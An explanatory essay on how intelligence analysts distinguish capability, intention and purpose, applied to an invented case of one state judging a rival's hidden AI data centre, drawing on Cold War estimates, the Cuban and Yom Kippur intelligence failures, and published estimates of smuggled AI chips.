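# Judging what a rival's hidden AI programme can do and what it is for

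## What capability, intention and purpose mean in intelligence work

Intelligence analysts judge, from incomplete information, what other states can do and what they plan to do. This is hardest when a government hides what it is doing. For most of the last century, the problem mainly concerned weapons, above all nuclear ones. It now also concerns artificial intelligence, since a state can run a large AI programme in an ordinary-looking building without telling anyone. A programme is covert when its government conceals its existence, scale or purpose.

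In an invented case, State A discovers a data centre (a building full of networked computers) that State B has never declared, inside an industrial site in State B. The site draws about 30 megawatts of electricity, roughly the average use of 25,000 American homes and a small fraction of what the largest AI data centres draw. The 30-megawatt figure, like every other number given for the two states, is illustrative.

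State A's analysts can think of three purposes for the site:

- Commercial computing for ordinary companies, which the owners hide because they obtained their chips in breach of State A's export controls (legal limits on selling advanced technology abroad).
- A limited military or intelligence job, such as sorting satellite photographs or translating intercepted messages.
- An attempt to build a frontier model, meaning an AI model at or near the highest ability reached anywhere at the time, for strategic advantage over State A.

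These look much the same in satellite images. To tell them apart, or even to argue about them usefully, analysts need to distinguish capability, intention and purpose, which people don't clearly separate in everyday speech.

### Capability, gross and net

The CIA took the word "capability" from the armed forces. In *Notes on 'Capabilities' in National Intelligence*, an essay the agency released in 1994, Abbot Smith adapted the military definition for intelligence work. He defined capabilities as courses of action that are within the power of a foreign nation or organisation and that would affect American security if carried out. The definition fits the invented case if "American security" is replaced with "State A's security".

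A capability in this sense is something a state could do, and equipment is only a means to it. Smith complained about estimates that used "capabilities" where the drafter should have written "resources". The building and its 30 megawatts are resources. "State B could train a model good enough to find serious flaws in foreign software by next summer" describes a capability, and so does "State B could translate all the radio traffic its army intercepts". An analyst who infers either capability from the resources has to make an argument about chips, skill and time, and any step of it could be wrong.

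Smith also wanted analysts to test capabilities against one another to see how many a state could carry out at once. This matters a good deal for a site of modest size, because chips used for months to train one large model cannot serve commercial customers during that time. The site may support all three purposes on paper, but it can probably support only one at a time at full scale.

A statement of capability does not indicate how likely the action is. Smith insisted on separating estimates of what a nation can do from prophecy about what it will do, though he let analysts drop the more improbable capabilities from a finished estimate. He thought that estimating capabilities had something scientific about it and could be taught.

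Smith also distinguishes gross from net capability. A gross capability ignores the other side's resistance. One of his examples is that the Chinese Communists could commit and support about 150,000 troops in Indochina, leaving aside whether the United States could have made that difficult or impossible. A net capability allows for resistance. For example, the Chinese Communists could take the island of Quemoy if only Chinese Nationalist forces opposed them.

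A state's gross capability changes only with its own strength, while its net capability also depends on the strength of its opponents. Suppose State B trains a model that is good at breaking into computer networks. Its gross capability has risen, but its net capability may have fallen if State A has meanwhile used better models to find and repair weak points in its own networks. The third purpose listed above concerns net capability, because "strategic advantage" means being ahead of a rival. State B may therefore gain no advantage from a model equal to last year's best, even if building it was a real achievement.

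Careless drafting hides what a capability is being measured against. Smith criticised an estimate that Soviet forces could "overrun" continental Europe within a fairly short time. He asked whether that meant against all the opposition the West could mount, or merely that the Soviets had enough men and trucks to spread across the continent if nobody stopped them. "State B could reach the frontier" is similarly ambiguous. It could mean the frontier on the day of the estimate or on the day State B finishes, and in a fast-moving field the frontier will have advanced between the two dates.

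Policymakers mostly want net estimates, which are harder to get. To judge whether a Soviet invasion of Western Europe would succeed, an analyst must assess American forces as well as Soviet ones, and Smith reported that his colleagues were solemnly warned not to. As a result, no national estimate described the actual military balance on the continent. *Notes on Intelligence Estimates*, which takes up his complaint, gives a more practical reason for the taboo, which is that keeping track of the enemy is already a full-time job. State A's analysts could easily end up in the same position. The harm that a hidden model could do depends on State A's own models and defences, and the companies and agencies that run those may not share the details with analysts who study State B.

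### Intention, objective, motive and purpose

In the late 1970s and early 1980s, the psychologist Frank Stech studied, for the US Navy's research office, how analysts estimate adversaries' intentions. According to the Nautilus Institute's summary, his 1980 report called for a definition of intentions that separates them from motivations, goals and capabilities. In *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo similarly separates an adversary's political intentions, which concern its foreign policy plans, from its motives for wanting to keep or change the existing order.

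An intention is what a state's leaders plan to do with an ability they have or seek. An objective is the result they hope the plan will achieve, and a motive is the reason they want that result. A programme's purpose is the use for which it exists.

The Soviet missiles in Cuba show why analysts need to distinguish an intention from the objective and motive behind it. Gary Schaub's *When Is Deterrence Necessary?* (2009) describes Nikita Khrushchev's decision to station nuclear missiles there as an attempt to deter an American effort at regime change that Khrushchev wrongly believed was coming. On this account, the intention was to put missiles in Cuba, the objective was to deter an attack, and the motive was fear. An American analyst could have known the intention in detail, including the ships and dates, and still have wrongly concluded that the motive was greed.

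Stech's *Estimates of Peacetime Soviet Naval Intentions* (1981) divides an intention into four elements: the action, its target, the situation that calls for it, and the time. Many estimates supply only one. One of Stech's examples, an estimate that Egypt's president, Nasser, might decide on some sort of military action as the least risky course left to him, names only a vague action. Another, that Egyptian hostility toward Israel was unlikely to diminish, names only a target. Hardly any event could prove either estimate wrong. "State B intends to dominate through AI" has the same problem. "If a border crisis breaks out, State B plans to use its model against State A's power grid in the first few days" has all four elements, and State A could look for evidence for or against each.

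Analysts leave out time more often than any other element. Stech noticed that estimates of Soviet naval capabilities had precise dates, because outsiders can work out the schedules for designing, building and delivering ships. Estimates of naval intentions had no dates, even when the analysts believed that the Soviets were following a plan. He saw no good reason for the difference, since a state can revise its building programme as easily as its behaviour. Estimates of an AI programme are likely to show the same difference. Analysts can work out roughly when a given number of chips could finish a given amount of training, but will be tempted to say nothing about when, or whether, anyone would use the result.

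A plan may also be conditional. Yarhi-Milo sorts adversaries into expansionist, opportunistic and status quo powers. Opportunistic powers would like the balance of power to shift in their favour but do not actively work for it, though they may keep plans for seizing an easy chance. State B's leaders could fit this description. They might have no plan to use a frontier model against anyone, but intend to reconsider if they get one.

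Analysts cannot safely infer a rival's intentions from its capabilities alone. They may work out the worst that the other side could do and conclude that it will do it. Stech called this inference the most dangerous of its type, though he found it rare in the naval estimates he sampled. Inferring from a rival's limited capabilities that it does not intend to act is no safer. Before Pearl Harbor, he notes, American naval analysts reasoned that Japan's navy was badly suited to controlling the seas and so would not undertake operations far from home.

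A programme's purpose is better evidence of intention than its raw capability is, but purpose and intention can differ. State B might build the site to translate intercepted messages and later, with new leaders or better chips, use it to train a frontier model. The site's original purpose would then be a poor guide to State B's plans. A programme's purpose may also have nothing to do with a foreign rival. Schaub contrasts two ways of reading a state's conduct, one in which leaders are trying to solve an external problem and one in which they act abroad mainly to hold together support at home. A ministry in State B might want its own computers mainly to avoid depending on another ministry's.

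Concealment does not settle the motive either. If the commercial explanation is right, the owners are hiding from State A's export controls, so State A's own policy is the reason for the secrecy. Stech (1979) argued in *Political and Military Intervention Estimation* that people tend to attribute another state's bad behaviour to its character and find it very hard to see it as a reaction to their own side's conduct.

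### Threat as capability multiplied by intent

In 1958 the political scientist J. David Singer put the two main terms into a formula:

$$\text{perceived threat} = \text{estimated capability} \times \text{estimated intent}$$

Charles Vandepeer's thesis *Rethinking Threat* (2011) traces how intelligence agencies came to think this way, and shows that British and American agencies were using the idea well before Singer wrote it down. Vandepeer does not suggest that analysts ever did the sum literally. The formula is a way of thinking, and its most useful feature is that it multiplies the two terms. As the security scholar Richard Betts put it, in a line Vandepeer quotes, if either term is zero the threat is zero.

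Suppose we measure threat by multiplying capability by hostile intent, each scored from 0 to 1. A well-armed friend with a capability of 0.9 and a hostile intent of 0.01 scores 0.009. If the friend arms itself to the maximum, raising its capability to 1, the score rises only to 0.010. If its intent rises to 0.10 instead, the score is 0.09, ten times the original. When one term is near zero, the product depends almost entirely on that term, and more precision about the other is nearly worthless. Likewise, the AI threat from a bitterly hostile state is close to zero if it has no chips and no prospect of getting them. Adding the terms instead of multiplying them would rank the friend, at 0.91, as a greater threat than an enemy that scores 0.4 on both, at 0.8.

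The invented case therefore gives three products of capability and intent, one for each explanation. If the site is commercial, its capability for that task may be quite high, but hostile intent is near zero. If it has a limited military purpose, both factors are significant, but the possible harm is limited. If State B is after a frontier model, intent is high but capability is uncertain, because nobody yet knows whether 30 megawatts is enough. An analyst who asks only "how threatening is the site?" mixes the three together and will probably work on the wrong factor.

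The formula has two problems here. First, it describes a single moment. Intent can rise from near zero in an afternoon, after a coup or a change of mind, while chips and buildings take months or years to arrive, so a low score is less reassuring when it rests on low intent than when it rests on low capability. Second, the two estimates are seldom independent. Schaub grants that capabilities hint at intent, since a state has little reason to pay for something it will never use, but adds that they leave open the conditions under which the state would use them. If State A's analysts infer hostile intent from the size of the site, they have counted the size twice. In the extreme case where they set intent equal to capability, the formula becomes capability squared, and doubling the estimate of the site's size quadruples the threat score without any new evidence about State B's plans.

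### What an AI programme consumes, and what shows from outside

To train a model, developers run calculations over a large body of data and adjust the model's internal numbers to improve its outputs. This takes thousands of specialised chips working in parallel for weeks or months, and electricity to run and cool them. It also takes researchers who can design the training and fix it when it fails, and data, including text, computer code, images, records of people doing tasks, and sometimes the outputs of a stronger model, a shortcut called distillation. Running the finished model also takes chips and power.

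Civil and military AI programmes use the same resources. A model that spots cracks in turbine blades and one that spots tanks in satellite photographs can share a design, a set of chips and a team, and differ only in their training images. A general language model does not need even that much change, since translating a customer's complaint and translating an intercepted order are nearly the same job. Inspectors can learn more about intended use from nuclear material than from chips, which have no physical property that separates civil from military use. Uranium for most power reactors contains under 5 per cent of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, while uranium for weapons contains about 90 per cent, and a laboratory can measure the proportion.

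| Input | What State A can often observe | What usually stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Power lines, transformers, cooling equipment, waste heat | How much of the power goes to AI chips |
| Chips | Orders, shipments, middlemen | How many arrived, of what type, and what they compute |
| Researchers | Job advertisements, publications, people who suddenly stop publishing | What they are working on, and how well it is going |
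| Data | Very little; perhaps heavy use of foreign AI services | What the data contain |

Electricity is the easiest of the four to observe, and estimates of the number of chips usually start from it. The quality of the training methods is barely visible, which makes capability hard to judge, because a good team can get far more out of the same chips than a poor one.

Other facts are about people. Stech's study describes analysts who infer plans from patterns of past behaviour, and he thought it inaccurate to say, as newspapers often did, that satellites can count missiles but only an old-fashioned spy can find out what the other side means to do with them. A spy would still help with part of the problem, because the site's chip inventory exists somewhere and so, presumably, does a document that states what the site is for. But a decision about how to use a powerful model may not have been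 made. State B's leaders may put it off until they have the model, and may then disagree about it. Smith made much the same point about whole countries, noting that their objectives change, sometimes without any change of government, and that they can pursue several incompatible ones at once.

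## Whether to judge by capability or by intention

Spies cannot report what State B's leaders plan to do with a powerful model if the leaders have not yet decided. State A could instead prepare for everything the site might make possible, whatever State B intends. Armies have taught a version of this rule for about a century, and others have followed it, including the Rumsfeld Commission on missile threats in 1998. Critics reply that nobody can prepare for everything, so somebody has to judge what the rival is likely to do.

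### The military rule

Intelligence officers once tried to guess the enemy commander's mission and deduce his next move from it. The US Army abandoned this method after the First World War. According to Kehm's *Notes on Some Aspects of Intelligence Estimates*, a reply to Smith, officers thought it involved too much clairvoyance and came close to urging a commander to stake everything on one guess. An instructor at the Army's staff school used to support this argument with the example of the German general von Kluck, who changed his mind four times in one day of that war and issued three different orders. An opponent who had correctly guessed his intentions could have been wrong a few hours later.

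Under the newer rule, the intelligence officer lists what the enemy will be able to do, and the commander compares each of his options with every item on the list before choosing. Kehm adds that, where there is evidence, the intelligence officer should also report which items are more likely.

Defenders of the rule prefer to judge by capabilities partly because analysts can count them. Capabilities also change slowly, since a fleet takes years to build, and governments find them hard to fake. Yarhi-Milo quotes the intelligence scholar Mark Lowenthal, who says that hiding large forces is impractical because they live in identifiable garrisons and have to exercise from time to time. But a government can easily promise peace without meaning it. The case for capabilities applies only partly to State B's site, because State A can measure the site's power supply but not the skill of its researchers.

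People often take the rule to mean planning for the worst, which Kehm considers a mistake. He recalls an officer, later a general, who taught subordinates to pick the option with the best chance against the enemy's most dangerous capability. The officer was assuming the enemy would do the most dangerous thing, which is itself a judgement of intention.

Suppose State A can either repair weak points in its own networks or sabotage the site. Repairs help if State B is training a model that can break into networks, and do no harm if it is renting computers to shops. Sabotage makes sense only if State B is after a frontier model, and could otherwise start a needless conflict. A planner who looks only at the worst case may choose sabotage, but applying the rule properly means checking both responses against all three explanations of the site, and State A will then probably start with the repairs.

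Kehm was also answering a Colonel Kirtland, who thought the rule worked only for the stronger side, made commanders too cautious, and ignored what the enemy might acquire between the estimate and the battle. Kehm replied that a weaker side can use the list to find the option that hurts it least. He largely accepted the charge of caution, but thought leaders should usually be cautious in matters of life and death. As for later acquisitions, the list is supposed to describe what the enemy will be able to do at the time of the action. State A would therefore have to count chips that State B is likely to install before State A's response takes effect.

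Kehm admitted faults only in how officers use the rule. Some pad the list with remote possibilities, and lazy ones stop after a single forecast. Good officers keep narrowing the list as circumstances change. Between September 1943 and the Normandy landings of June 1944, Italy dropped out of the war, Germany committed forces elsewhere, and the Allies developed new equipment. By June, the Germans could do far less against a landing than anyone could have predicted the previous September.

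### Smith's grounds for leaving things out

Padding is a bigger problem in national estimates, because a whole country can do far more things than an army in the field. Smith argued that analysts have to leave most of them out as either unimportant or improbable. He knew this went against military teaching, which condemned leaving out anything because it seemed improbable. Some teachers even held that a commander must assume the enemy would use every capability it had. Smith doubted that any competent commander had ever done so.

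Smith accepted three grounds for calling an action improbable, and gave a warning about each. The first is that the action would serve none of the country's objectives. Britain could certainly have conquered Iceland in the 1950s, which would have harmed American security, but the conquest would have served no known British aim. Because objectives change and conflict with one another, he would apply this test only to an objective that was genuine, deeply felt and virtually certain to govern what the country did.

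An action may also go against the political, moral or psychological compulsions of a country or its rulers. Smith thought that no foreseeable American government would launch a preventive war against the Soviet Union. But he noted that few people would have thought Tito capable of turning against Stalin, the Germans of supporting Hitler, or the United States of abandoning isolationism. Analysts should therefore reject many courses of action as improbable but none as impossible.

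Finally, the consequences may be so bad that the action would not be worth taking. Smith thought that this reason alone excluded very little, because most disastrous actions fail the other tests anyway, and the few that remain are usually military and too important to leave out. He thought it highly improbable that the Soviets would deliberately risk general war with the United States, yet every estimate on the Soviet Union included their ability to wage one.

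State A's analysts might drop the frontier-model explanation on the grounds that State B's leaders care mainly about economic growth, that they are cautious by temperament, or that discovery would bring ruinous sanctions. On Smith's reasoning, the explanation should stay in the report even if all three points are true, because a mistake about it would matter so much. He thought policymakers were entitled to see between two and half a dozen alternatives, with the reasons for ranking them, and that analysts who described only the action they expected had excluded too much.

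### Rosato's case that intentions are unknowable

Smith assumed that analysts can judge intentions well enough to rank a rival's options. The political scientist Sebastian Rosato argued in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (2014) that they cannot do this for great powers, because neither a state's domestic characteristics nor its behaviour is a reliable guide to its intentions, by which he means its plans for threatening or using force. He set out the steps of the argument in *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, a 2015 policy brief for the journal International Security.

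He begins by pointing out that even in an open democracy, only a handful of people know the plans for using force against a major rival, and they can keep quiet or lie.

Outsiders therefore have to infer the plans, and Rosato argues that a state's domestic character does not help them much. Even with the archives open, scholars still dispute whether Imperial Germany and the Soviet Union wanted security or hegemony. If outsiders did know a state's goal, they still might not know how it planned to achieve it, because a state that wants only security may plan to get it by eliminating its rivals. Shared ideology does not guarantee peace. Rosato counts Germany in 1914 as a liberal great power, and it went to war with four other liberal great powers. Democratic leaders, who supposedly answer to a peaceful public, can exploit their authority and privileged information to get their way.

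He finds behaviour no more informative. Great powers rarely disarm much, since disarming may leave them vulnerable. Their choice of weapons reveals little, because governments have not managed to separate offensive weapons from defensive ones, for example at the World Disarmament Conference in 1932. Joining an institution also reveals little, because nobody can force a powerful state to obey it. A state's past conduct is a guide only if the same leader, with the same goals, faces the same circumstances at home and abroad.

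States also have reasons to mislead. They may want to hide planned aggression, or to look more threatening than they are to deter attack. Even an accurate reading of a state's plans could soon be out of date, because leaders change or reconsider and technology changes what is possible.

Rosato concludes that great powers will treat any adverse shift in power as a threat, and that the United States and China are bound to compete intensely if China completes its rise. If State A's analysts accepted this, they would measure State B's computing power and stop asking what it was for.

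Rosato later expanded the argument into a book, *Intentions in Great Power Politics*. According to a review by Irfan (2023), Rosato tested the argument on five periods in which great powers seemed to trust each other, including the rapprochement between Britain and the United States from 1895 to 1906 and the end of the Cold War. He found that in each period the governments remained acutely uncertain about each other. Britain stopped competing with the United States because it lacked the resources to compete everywhere. Irfan doubts whether the Soviet Union of the late 1980s, which could no longer afford the contest, still counts as a great power for this test. He also asks how intentions, which exist in individual minds, add up to the intention of a state. That question matters for a hidden programme because the ministry that runs the site and the leaders who pay for it may want different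 things.

### The replies to Rosato

Charles Glaser, Andrew Kydd, Mark Haas and John Owen answered Rosato in the same journal, in the exchange *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (2015). Rostoks (2017) sums up their main points in *Identifying intentions*.

Glaser and Kydd dispute that uncertainty should lead states to compete. They grant that states cannot be certain of each other's intentions, but argue that a rational state should cooperate once its confidence that the other side will reciprocate passes some threshold, which may be well short of certainty. In other work, both also dispute Rosato's premise about behaviour, arguing that a state can show peaceful intentions through actions that would require an aggressive state to give up too much.

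A small game with illustrative payoffs shows where the threshold comes from. Let *p* be the probability that the other side cooperates. Each side gets 10 if both cooperate and 4 if both compete. A state that competes against a cooperative partner gets 8, and one that cooperates and is betrayed gets 0. Cooperating is the better choice when

$$10p + 0(1-p) > 8p + 4(1-p)$$

which means when *p* is greater than two thirds. If betrayal costs 20 instead of leaving the state with 0, the threshold rises to about 0.92. If it costs 1,000, the threshold is about 0.998, and the state needs something close to the certainty that Rosato says it can never have. Much of the dispute therefore comes down to how bad a mistake would be. State A can tolerate more doubt about the site if it could repair its networks within weeks of an attack than if one attack could cripple it.

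Rosato's argument depends on the assumption that capabilities are a more reliable basis for judgement than intentions, but he does not defend it at length. Haas and Owen dispute it, arguing that states "frequently make major errors in judging others' capabilities". Rostoks adds a finding by Thomas Christensen and Jack Snyder that European governments misjudged whether attackers or defenders had the advantage before both world wars. Haas also disputes the premise about domestic character, arguing that the greater the ideological distance between two states, the more threatening each will seem to the other. This explains what leaders perceive but does not show that their perceptions are correct, so it only partly answers Rosato.

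In *Against Optimism*, a chapter of his book, Rosato has to deal with the further objection that several clues that each reveal little may be reliable in combination. If five independent clues are each twice as probable under one explanation as under another, the five together are 32 times as probable. But clues about a covert programme are often not independent, because a single ministry may have planted several of them.

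### What agencies and leaders look at in practice

Yarhi-Milo studied which evidence governments have used. She reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports and interviewed former officials. Her three cases are American views of the Soviet Union under President Carter and during President Reagan's second term, and British views of Nazi Germany before the Second World War. She did not try to establish who had judged correctly.

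She found that intelligence agencies infer intentions from military inventories. American agencies disagreed about Soviet intentions in the late 1970s, but all of them reasoned from Soviet strategic power, and those that rated it higher also expected a more aggressive foreign policy. In the 1980s they treated the conciliatory moves of the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, as tactical, and they revised their estimates only in mid-1989, about a year after Reagan had changed his mind.

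The British chiefs of staff reasoned similarly in the 1930s. In April 1938 they estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942. The British military attaché in Berlin, who also reasoned from the state of the German army, correctly named the autumn of 1939. Yarhi-Milo acknowledges that the chiefs are weaker evidence for her claim than the Americans are, because the Foreign Office had the main responsibility for political intelligence.

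Political leaders relied on what the other side did and on their own impressions of the people they met. Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, sent him a table that sorted Soviet conduct into benign, neutral and malignant, and left out military capabilities. The invasion of Afghanistan changed Carter's view of Soviet aims, partly because he felt that Leonid Brezhnev had betrayed an understanding they reached in Vienna six months earlier. His secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, thought the invasion was an aberration. Reagan came to trust Gorbachev over four summits. Neville Chamberlain came away from meeting Hitler in September 1938 with the impression of "a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word".

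Yarhi-Milo attributes the agencies' habit to their expertise. They spend most of their effort tracking weapons, so they draw on what they know best when asked what a rival intends. Leaders respond to vivid, personal information and more readily believe evidence that fits their existing views. Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019), in *Price of Peace*, found the same tendency in how people interpret costly signals.

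Latvian officials fall somewhere in between. The ten senior decision-makers Rostoks interviewed considered Russia's military strength crucial but also looked at its domestic politics and its breaches of international norms. Latvia kept its defence spending low after joining NATO in 2004, even as Russia modernised its forces, which a government that reasoned from capabilities alone would hardly have done.

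Yarhi-Milo also found that American estimators' reasoning was circular. They projected Soviet forces from assumptions about Soviet intentions, then used the projections as evidence of those intentions. State A's analysts would be doing the same if they assumed that State B wanted a frontier model, concluded that the site held the best chips, and then cited the chips as proof that State B wanted the model.

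### Team B

In 1976 a panel of outside experts accused the CIA of relying too heavily on evidence about Soviet weapons. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of private citizens, suspected that the CIA's annual estimates of Soviet nuclear forces understated the threat. The agency's director, George H. W. Bush, agreed to let outsiders write competing estimates from the same secret evidence. Two groups studied Soviet air defences and missile accuracy. The third, usually called "Team B", made the accusation about weapons evidence. It was led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes and studied Soviet strategic objectives.

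Pipes's panel argued that the agency's analysts counted weapons and then interpreted the totals as if Soviet leaders thought like Americans, who mostly wanted enough missiles to deter an attack. The panel said the analysts had neglected Soviet military writing, ideology and history, which it thought pointed to a plan to fight and win a nuclear war. The panel's criticism of their method was fair, because analysts who believed they were reporting only hardware had also assumed an intention.

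But the panel then made the opposite mistake, inferring capabilities from the intention it had settled on, with little evidence for them. It projected about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, roughly twice as many as the Soviets turned out to have. It found no sign that the Soviets had deployed a way to detect submarines without using sound, but suggested that they might have done so unseen. Raymond Garthoff, a former CIA analyst of the Soviet Union, later concluded that nearly all the panel's specific criticisms had been wrong, and that the errors always overstated the danger. The organisers had deliberately chosen members who took a sombre view of the Soviet threat, so the exercise could not show how neutral readers would have interpreted the same Soviet texts.

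Analysts of a covert programme will find it harder to resist the panel's reasoning about the submarines, because State B really is hiding something. They can always explain missing evidence as successful concealment, and if they do, no observation could count against their conclusion.

### Cuba in 1962 and Egypt in 1973

In September 1962 the American agencies had to judge whether the Soviet Union, which was shipping large quantities of arms to Cuba, would station nuclear missiles there. They judged the capability correctly, recognising in their estimate of 19 September that the Soviets could gain considerable military advantage from such missiles. But they thought a deployment unlikely, because it would be incompatible with Soviet practice and would require a much greater willingness to take risks than Soviet leaders had shown. The first missiles had already reached Cuba that month, and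 an American spy plane photographed the sites on 14 October.

That judgement reflects all of Smith's grounds for exclusion, since the analysts thought the deployment would not fit Soviet policy, Soviet temperament or a sensible weighing of the consequences. They did follow his advice far enough to discuss it as a possibility. They were also wrong about Soviet practice, because in 1959 the Soviet Union had briefly stationed nuclear-armed missiles in East Germany. This became widely known only decades later.

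In 1964 Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's estimating office, defended the reasoning that had led its analysts to miss the Soviet missile deployment in Cuba. He argued that they had been right about where Soviet interests lay, but could not believe that Khrushchev would make such a mistake. If so, a judgement of intention depends on the rival weighing risks much as the analyst does. The CIA's director, John McCone, guessed correctly that the missiles were coming by starting from the equipment. He saw little reason for the Soviets to install advanced anti-aircraft missiles in Cuba unless they wanted to stop American planes from photographing something more important.

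Israeli military intelligence made a different mistake in 1973. Its analysts believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft that could strike Israeli air bases and missiles that could deter Israel from bombing Egyptian cities. Egypt still lacked the aircraft and had only just begun to receive the missiles, so the analysts concluded that it would not attack and interpreted the troops massing along the Suez Canal as an exercise. On 5 October they still rated the probability of war as low, and Egypt and Syria attacked the next day.

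The analysts had good evidence for their belief, because Egypt's leaders had once reasoned this way. But in October 1972 President Anwar Sadat told his commanders to prepare for a war with the weapons they had. He planned to cross the canal, hold a narrow strip on the far side protected by anti-aircraft missiles on his own bank, and so break a diplomatic deadlock without reconquering the whole of Sinai. Egypt was strong enough for this, though too weak for the larger war the analysts had in mind. Their low estimate of Egypt's ability led them to misjudge its intention, and so to explain away direct evidence of the attack.

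McCone's reasoning would have helped in 1973 too, since the Egyptian army had spent years acquiring what it needed to cross the canal. Yet Israel could not have relied on the military rule alone, because most of its army were reservists, and keeping them in uniform for months would have crippled the economy. That spring it had taken expensive precautions against an attack that did not come. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, had called that attack unlikely, so he gained credibility shortly before the real attack, when his judgment should have been doubted.

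### What each approach assumes about the other

The Egyptian case shows how a judgement of capability can depend on an assumption about aims. Nobody can judge whether a state is able to attack successfully without deciding what would count as success. Kehm similarly argued, against Smith's idea of a gross capability, that the list of things a state can do is endless if analysts ignore all circumstances. Analysts have to shorten the list, and they usually do so largely by relying on a belief about what the rival might want. State A, for example, has presumably not investigated every 30-megawatt building in friendly countries. In Singer's formula, it scored their hostile intent near zero before it counted any chips.

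Judgements of intention also contain assumptions about ability. Leaders plan according to what they think they can do, which may be more or less than the analyst thinks they can do. Their plans also grow with their means. In *The Challenge of Studying What China Wants* (2026), an exchange of letters between Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues, one contributor argues that China's tolerance of risk has risen with its capabilities, even if its goals have stayed the same. If that is right, a sound estimate of a rival's intentions can go out of date simply because the rival has bought more equipment.

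As a modest remedy, Kehm suggested that each estimate have a separate paragraph on intentions, where analysts either set out the evidence for them or admit that there is none. State A's analysts could then write, under capability, that 30 megawatts is too little to train a frontier model. They would need separate evidence to claim that State B is not trying to train one, because its engineers may believe that 30 megawatts is enough.

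## Estimating how much computing power a hidden programme has

To judge whether 30 megawatts is too little for a particular use, State A's analysts first have to estimate how many chips it could run. They can add up the AI chips that State B has made or bought, then subtract those whose owners State A can already name. Or they can look at a site's power lines, cooling equipment and buildings and infer what is probably inside. The supply estimate covers the whole country but doesn't show where any of the chips are, and a site estimate covers only one place, which State A must already have found.

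AI chips vary widely in computing power, so analysts usually count them in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of an Nvidia H100, an American chip that went on sale in 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chips smuggled into China, converts between chips by comparing how many 8-bit calculations (arithmetic on low-precision numbers) each can do in a second. By its figures, an older Nvidia A100 has about a third of the computing power of an H100, and a newer B200 has about two and a half times as much as an H100. A shipment of 1,000 chips might therefore hold anywhere from about 300 to 2,500 H100-equivalents, so a customs record that lists only the number of chips isn't enough to estimate their computing power closely.

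### Chips made, minus chips traced

Outsiders can count the world's AI chips fairly well because few companies make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory AI chips need. They also think no state could currently run a secret factory able to make frontier AI chips.

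Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them. Chinese owners hold about 1.1 million of the rest, and the other 3.4 million belong to small known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work would trace much of this remainder too, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

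This bound is loose because a million chips is about 5 per cent of the total, so a 5 per cent error in the count of chips produced could double the remainder or wipe it out. The subtraction also assumes that chips with known owners are not used for secret work. But a well-known company could do secret work for its government in a publicly known building, and its chips would not be counted as missing.

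The total computing power of a single country such as State B includes three parts that are hard to estimate: chips smuggled in, chips rented abroad and chips made at home. Researchers have studied smuggling most closely.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of all the AI computing power in the country. Epoch thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

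The researchers began by listing twelve cases from 2024 and 2025 in which, according to indictments or journalists, chips had left legitimate channels for China. The smallest involves a college student and six A100s. Together the cases come to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them make up nearly 90 per cent of that. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through a front company. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 of them in Megaspeed's data centres, which leaves 50,000 missing. (This is the supply method in miniature, and it has the same weakness, since a missing chip is not necessarily in China.)

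Epoch then adjusted the total in both directions:

$$\text{chips smuggled} \approx \frac{\text{chips alleged} \times \text{share that really arrived}}{\text{share of smuggling that comes to light}}$$

Most of the allegations have not been proved in court, so Epoch discounted the top of the fraction, which lowers the estimate. It assumed that the reporting was about 80 per cent accurate and discounted the big cases separately. For Supermicro, it assumed that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth of servers reached China, although the indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth there. For Megaspeed, it allowed for the possibility that none of the missing chips reached China.

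The denominator, the share of smuggling that has been detected, raises the estimate by much more. Epoch's median assumption is that this share is a quarter. It based the figure partly on research into other hidden crimes, rather than measuring it directly. Investigators detect about 25 per cent of tax evasion and 33 per cent of corporate fraud. Epoch thinks chip smuggling is easier to detect than some other illicit trades, because catching a repeat offender can also reveal earlier shipments.

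This calculation gives a median of about 530,000. A quarter of that is roughly 130,000, so the model counts a little under half of the alleged chips as having both existed and arrived. With that 130,000 held fixed, the total is 1.3 million at a detection rate of 10 per cent and about 160,000 at 80 per cent. Epoch considered detection rates between those two plausible, though in a note it puts the upper end at 60 per cent. Nearly all the width of the estimate therefore comes from the detection rate, which nobody has observed. Finding more cases will narrow the estimate only if they also show how many were missed.

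Epoch also estimated the total by multiplying the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells. For 2024 it used between 38 and 150 sellers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. One seller at the top of that range sells as many chips as 59 at the bottom, so the estimate depends on a few large dealers. The Financial Times reported that one of them, Gate of the Era, sold nearly $400 million worth in about three months of 2025. After adding an allowance for buyers who import chips without a dealer, Epoch's median estimate was 700,000, with a range from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

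The published estimate is a weighted average of the two, with more weight on the first. Averaging gives a narrower range than either estimate alone, which is justified if their errors are unrelated. The errors are probably somewhat related, because several cases appear on both lists and much of the evidence came from the same newspapers.

Other researchers have reached similar totals. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought in 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk put the cumulative figure at 452,000 H100-equivalents. The agreement between these totals is weaker evidence because the estimates aren't independent. Zakaria started from Grunewald and Fist's estimate, and Epoch took much of its seller model from them.

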